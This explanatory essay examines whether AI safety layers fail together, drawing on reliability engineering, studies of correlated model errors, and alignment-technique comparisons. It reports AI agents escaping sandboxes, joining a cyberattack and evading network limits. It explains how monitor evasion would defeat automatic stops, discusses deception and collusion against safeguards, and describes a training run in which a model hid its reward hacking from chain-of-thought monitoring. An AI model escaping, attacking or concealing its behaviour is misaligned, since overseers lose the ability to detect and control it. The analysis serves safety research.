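In the May framework, OpenAI wrote that it ran its models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and restricted their outgoing connections by default. It listed this under threats from insiders, next to staff screening. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July the models themselves escaped: thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, and on August 18 it announced better security and monitoring for its sandboxes.

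The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of that document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The May framework had already listed employee reports as one way of detecting incidents, so OpenAI had presumably found the existing arrangements inadequate.

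OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes in August. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during a test. OpenAI wrote that this had exposed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", and again paused the training of its most capable models. Kahn's conclusion that the August measures were insufficient is hard to dispute. OpenAI's explanation describes a hole in one layer. An investigator following Reason would also ask why the August work had missed it, and whether the same oversight had left holes elsewhere.

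OpenAI may have missed some of what went wrong that weekend. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. This is unconfirmed, but if true, outsiders publicly reported an incident that OpenAI had not. A company can learn only from the incidents it knows about, so its promises to investigate them are worth less if its monitoring misses some.

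After OpenAI's first pause, its rival Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios. This may be true, but the absence of a pause at Anthropic is weak evidence for it.

### What OpenAI changed

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28 during the second pause, proposes a stricter way of arguing for safety. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, and calls them an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. A full safety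 case would have to justify any claim about the combined strength of the layers, so it would be the natural place to argue that they do not share weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, uses the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle" and divides the safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse. Safeguards at public release cannot stop a model that escaped during research, so these stages are not three slices in Reason's sense. The depth at each stage depends on how many safeguards operate within it.

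The research stage now has several safeguards against failures like the one in September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each measure can limit the damage if the one before it fails. But the automatic stop works only if the monitor detects the breach, and the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order. A model that could evade the monitor would also avoid triggering the automatic stop, and would probably delay the order.

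## Whether AI safety layers fail together

OpenAI's automatic stop depends on its monitor, so the two together protect less than two independent safeguards would. How much less depends on how often one fails when the other does, which a list of layers does not show.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a developer who can rely on either one technique that fails with probability 0.01 or ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that probability is 0.1, and the single technique would be safer.

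Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for such cases. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures has a common cause that disables every layer at once, and that the rest strike each layer separately. If n layers each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term does not contain n, so adding layers cannot reduce it. With p = 0.1, the results are:

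| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

The third layer removes about 40% of the risk that two layers leave, but the next seven together remove only about 7% of what is left. With three layers, halving β would reduce the risk to 0.006, which adding layers alone could not achieve. In Hendrycks's textbook example, three layers let through 1 harmful request in 1,000, but they would let through about 11 if a tenth of each layer's failures had a common cause.

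A common cause can be a shared difficulty as well as an event like the cost-cutting at Bhopal. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their mathematics to software that AI both writes and checks. The chance that a flaw gets past both stages is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are difficult for both.

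Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each of two filters misses half of those and none of the others. Each filter then misses 10% of all harmful requests. Even if the filters err independently on the hard requests, a quarter of those will get past both. That is 5% of all harmful requests, five times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

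Dung and Mai ask which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Three of the seven techniques they examine train a model on feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's judgments, based on written rules. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers.

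The other four are less common today. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside an AI system that goes with a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.

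They check each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to pay for safety, usually in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the safeguards.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
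- **Evaluation:** judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The published table and text disagree in places. Where they do, the cell below gives the table's verdict first and the text's second.

| Does the technique fail under this condition? | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
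|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear / yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no / yes | no / yes | no | no | yes |

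RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five failure conditions because all three rely on feedback and fit into the same standard training process. A developer who stacks these three techniques, which are also the easiest to adopt, therefore gets much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

The disagreements between table and text affect the paper's advice. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these techniques have the fewest failure conditions. But in their text, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. Their discussion also omits generalization from representation engineering's weaknesses, although both the table and the detailed analysis include it.

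They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, since at least one of the two should withstand any single condition except dangerous generalization, which would defeat both. Both would also fail if collusion and deception occurred together, because collusion would defeat debate and deception would defeat representation engineering. This could easily happen, since a model that deceives its developers seems more likely than others to collude against them.

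Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. It also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, so it does not cover many of the safeguards OpenAI relies on. Its main result is still plausible because the three feedback techniques all depend on the feedback being right.

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, which uses a Swiss cheese figure for humanity's survival. Humanity survives if any one of four layers holds: scientific barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on research into such AI, AI whose goals keep it from destroying humanity, or oversight that can detect and disable dangerous systems.

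Cappelen and colleagues note that the odds depend on whether the holes in the layers are independent. They estimate each layer's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. This is correct, because such estimates can be multiplied even if the layers are not independent. The assumption makes a large difference for the last layer, oversight, which is needed only once the AI is already extremely powerful and has dangerous goals, when oversight is hardest.

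### Programs that make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested directly whether failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, had 27 programmers at two universities each work alone on a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Across a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe this experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

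Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screening of 200 cases. Across a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the programming language often did not help. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

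Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the improvement probably came from outvoting it. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones, as the beta-factor model would predict.

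Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a less favorable result in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems in five languages, leaving out problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%.

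Using different models was the most effective way to diversify the programs, while changing the prompt made little difference. But the most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than its better member alone (97% versus 98%). Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. Test results alone can therefore make a set of programs look more diverse than it is.

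### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Goel and colleagues measured how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend, and also reports that models from the same developer or with the same architecture make more similar errors.

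Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. They suggest that weaker models make the same simple mistakes, which stronger ones avoid. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models produced none.

The studies measured different things, so both results may be correct. The two 2025 studies looked mainly at multiple-choice questions and counted models as similar when they chose the same wrong option. The programming study counted two programs as similar when they failed the same test, even if their wrong results differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also points out that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and better models may choose those more often. It is therefore unclear whether shared errors become more common as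 models improve. None of the three studies included the leading models of late 2026, but all three found more shared errors than would be expected if errors were independent.

### When one model checks another

Safeguards usually do different jobs, unlike voting programs, which all do the same one. The evidence on shared errors therefore applies best to safeguards in which one model evaluates another's output, such as AI monitors and AI feedback.

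Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that all of them favored models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. A monitor with the same bias would be most lenient toward models that make the same mistakes it does.

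Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to a test of two safeguards. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers. With that correlation, two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept about 3% of them, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

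They then tried two ways of reducing shared errors across 15 models. One used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim 9% of the time, compared with 13% for pairs of written answers. The rate was lower only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were still just as correlated as those of the written answers.

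The other was to pair models from different families. With one type of probe, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly. A developer who buys a second monitor from another company may therefore gain little, particularly if the new monitor is less accurate. Correlation would matter more for much more accurate checkers. If each erred only once in a thousand cases, nearly all the remaining shared errors would come from the correlation.

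Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the method cannot show that two models share no errors, because it cannot distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two that are right.

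These results apply much less to a sandbox or a network block, which does not judge claims and so cannot share a model's misjudgments. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. For a checker that is itself an AI model, he proposes comparing how often it misses flaws made by the model it checks with how often it misses flaws planted from elsewhere. If it misses the model's own flaws more often, the two are not independent. This would be a useful test for a company's monitors, but Ghanem reports no results from it.

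Most of these experiments also used ordinary questions and test cases. A capable adversary may look for cases that get past several layers, so joint failure could be more common than such tests suggest.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Layers can also weaken each other. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Developers can look for reward hacking in a model's chain of thought. One small training run also penalized the model for what it wrote there.

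Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the reasoning mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

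The run is a single case, and it is closer to an experiment than to an accident in a deployed system because it did not contribute to any production model. But it shows a dependence that the beta-factor model leaves out, because one safeguard, the penalty, made the other less effective, rather than an outside cause disabling both. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would have reported an improvement.

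### What STAMP adds

On a list of layers, the penalty and the monitor would count as two safeguards. An engineer using STAMP, Leveson's method of treating safety as a control problem, would draw the written reasoning as feedback from the model to its developers. The diagram would show the penalty acting on the same feedback that the monitor needs. However, this is easy to see in hindsight, and an engineer who did not know that the penalty reached the reasoning would have left out that link.

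In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's approach to AI more broadly. They argue that developers focus on the parts of a system, through benchmarks, filters and red teaming, and neglect how the parts work together with people and institutions. Like Leveson, they object to multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components.

One of their examples is a model that helped American healthcare providers decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. The model could predict costs accurately and still direct care to the wrong people, so an extra layer that checked its predictions against actual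 costs would not have detected the problem. An engineer using STAMP would be led to ask whether cost accurately measured illness.

Kroll and colleagues are less fair to the Swiss cheese model, which they say assumes that failures are random. Reason's latent conditions are not random, and his followers could have counted the choice of measure among them. STAMP's advantage, as with the Mars Polar Lander, is that it leads analysts to question such choices earlier.

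It is much less certain that asking such questions prevents harm. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from past disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal, and an analyst who already knows what went wrong can make almost any method look good. A fair test would assign some development teams to use STAMP before release and others to use a list of layers, then compare the hazards each group found and the incidents that followed.
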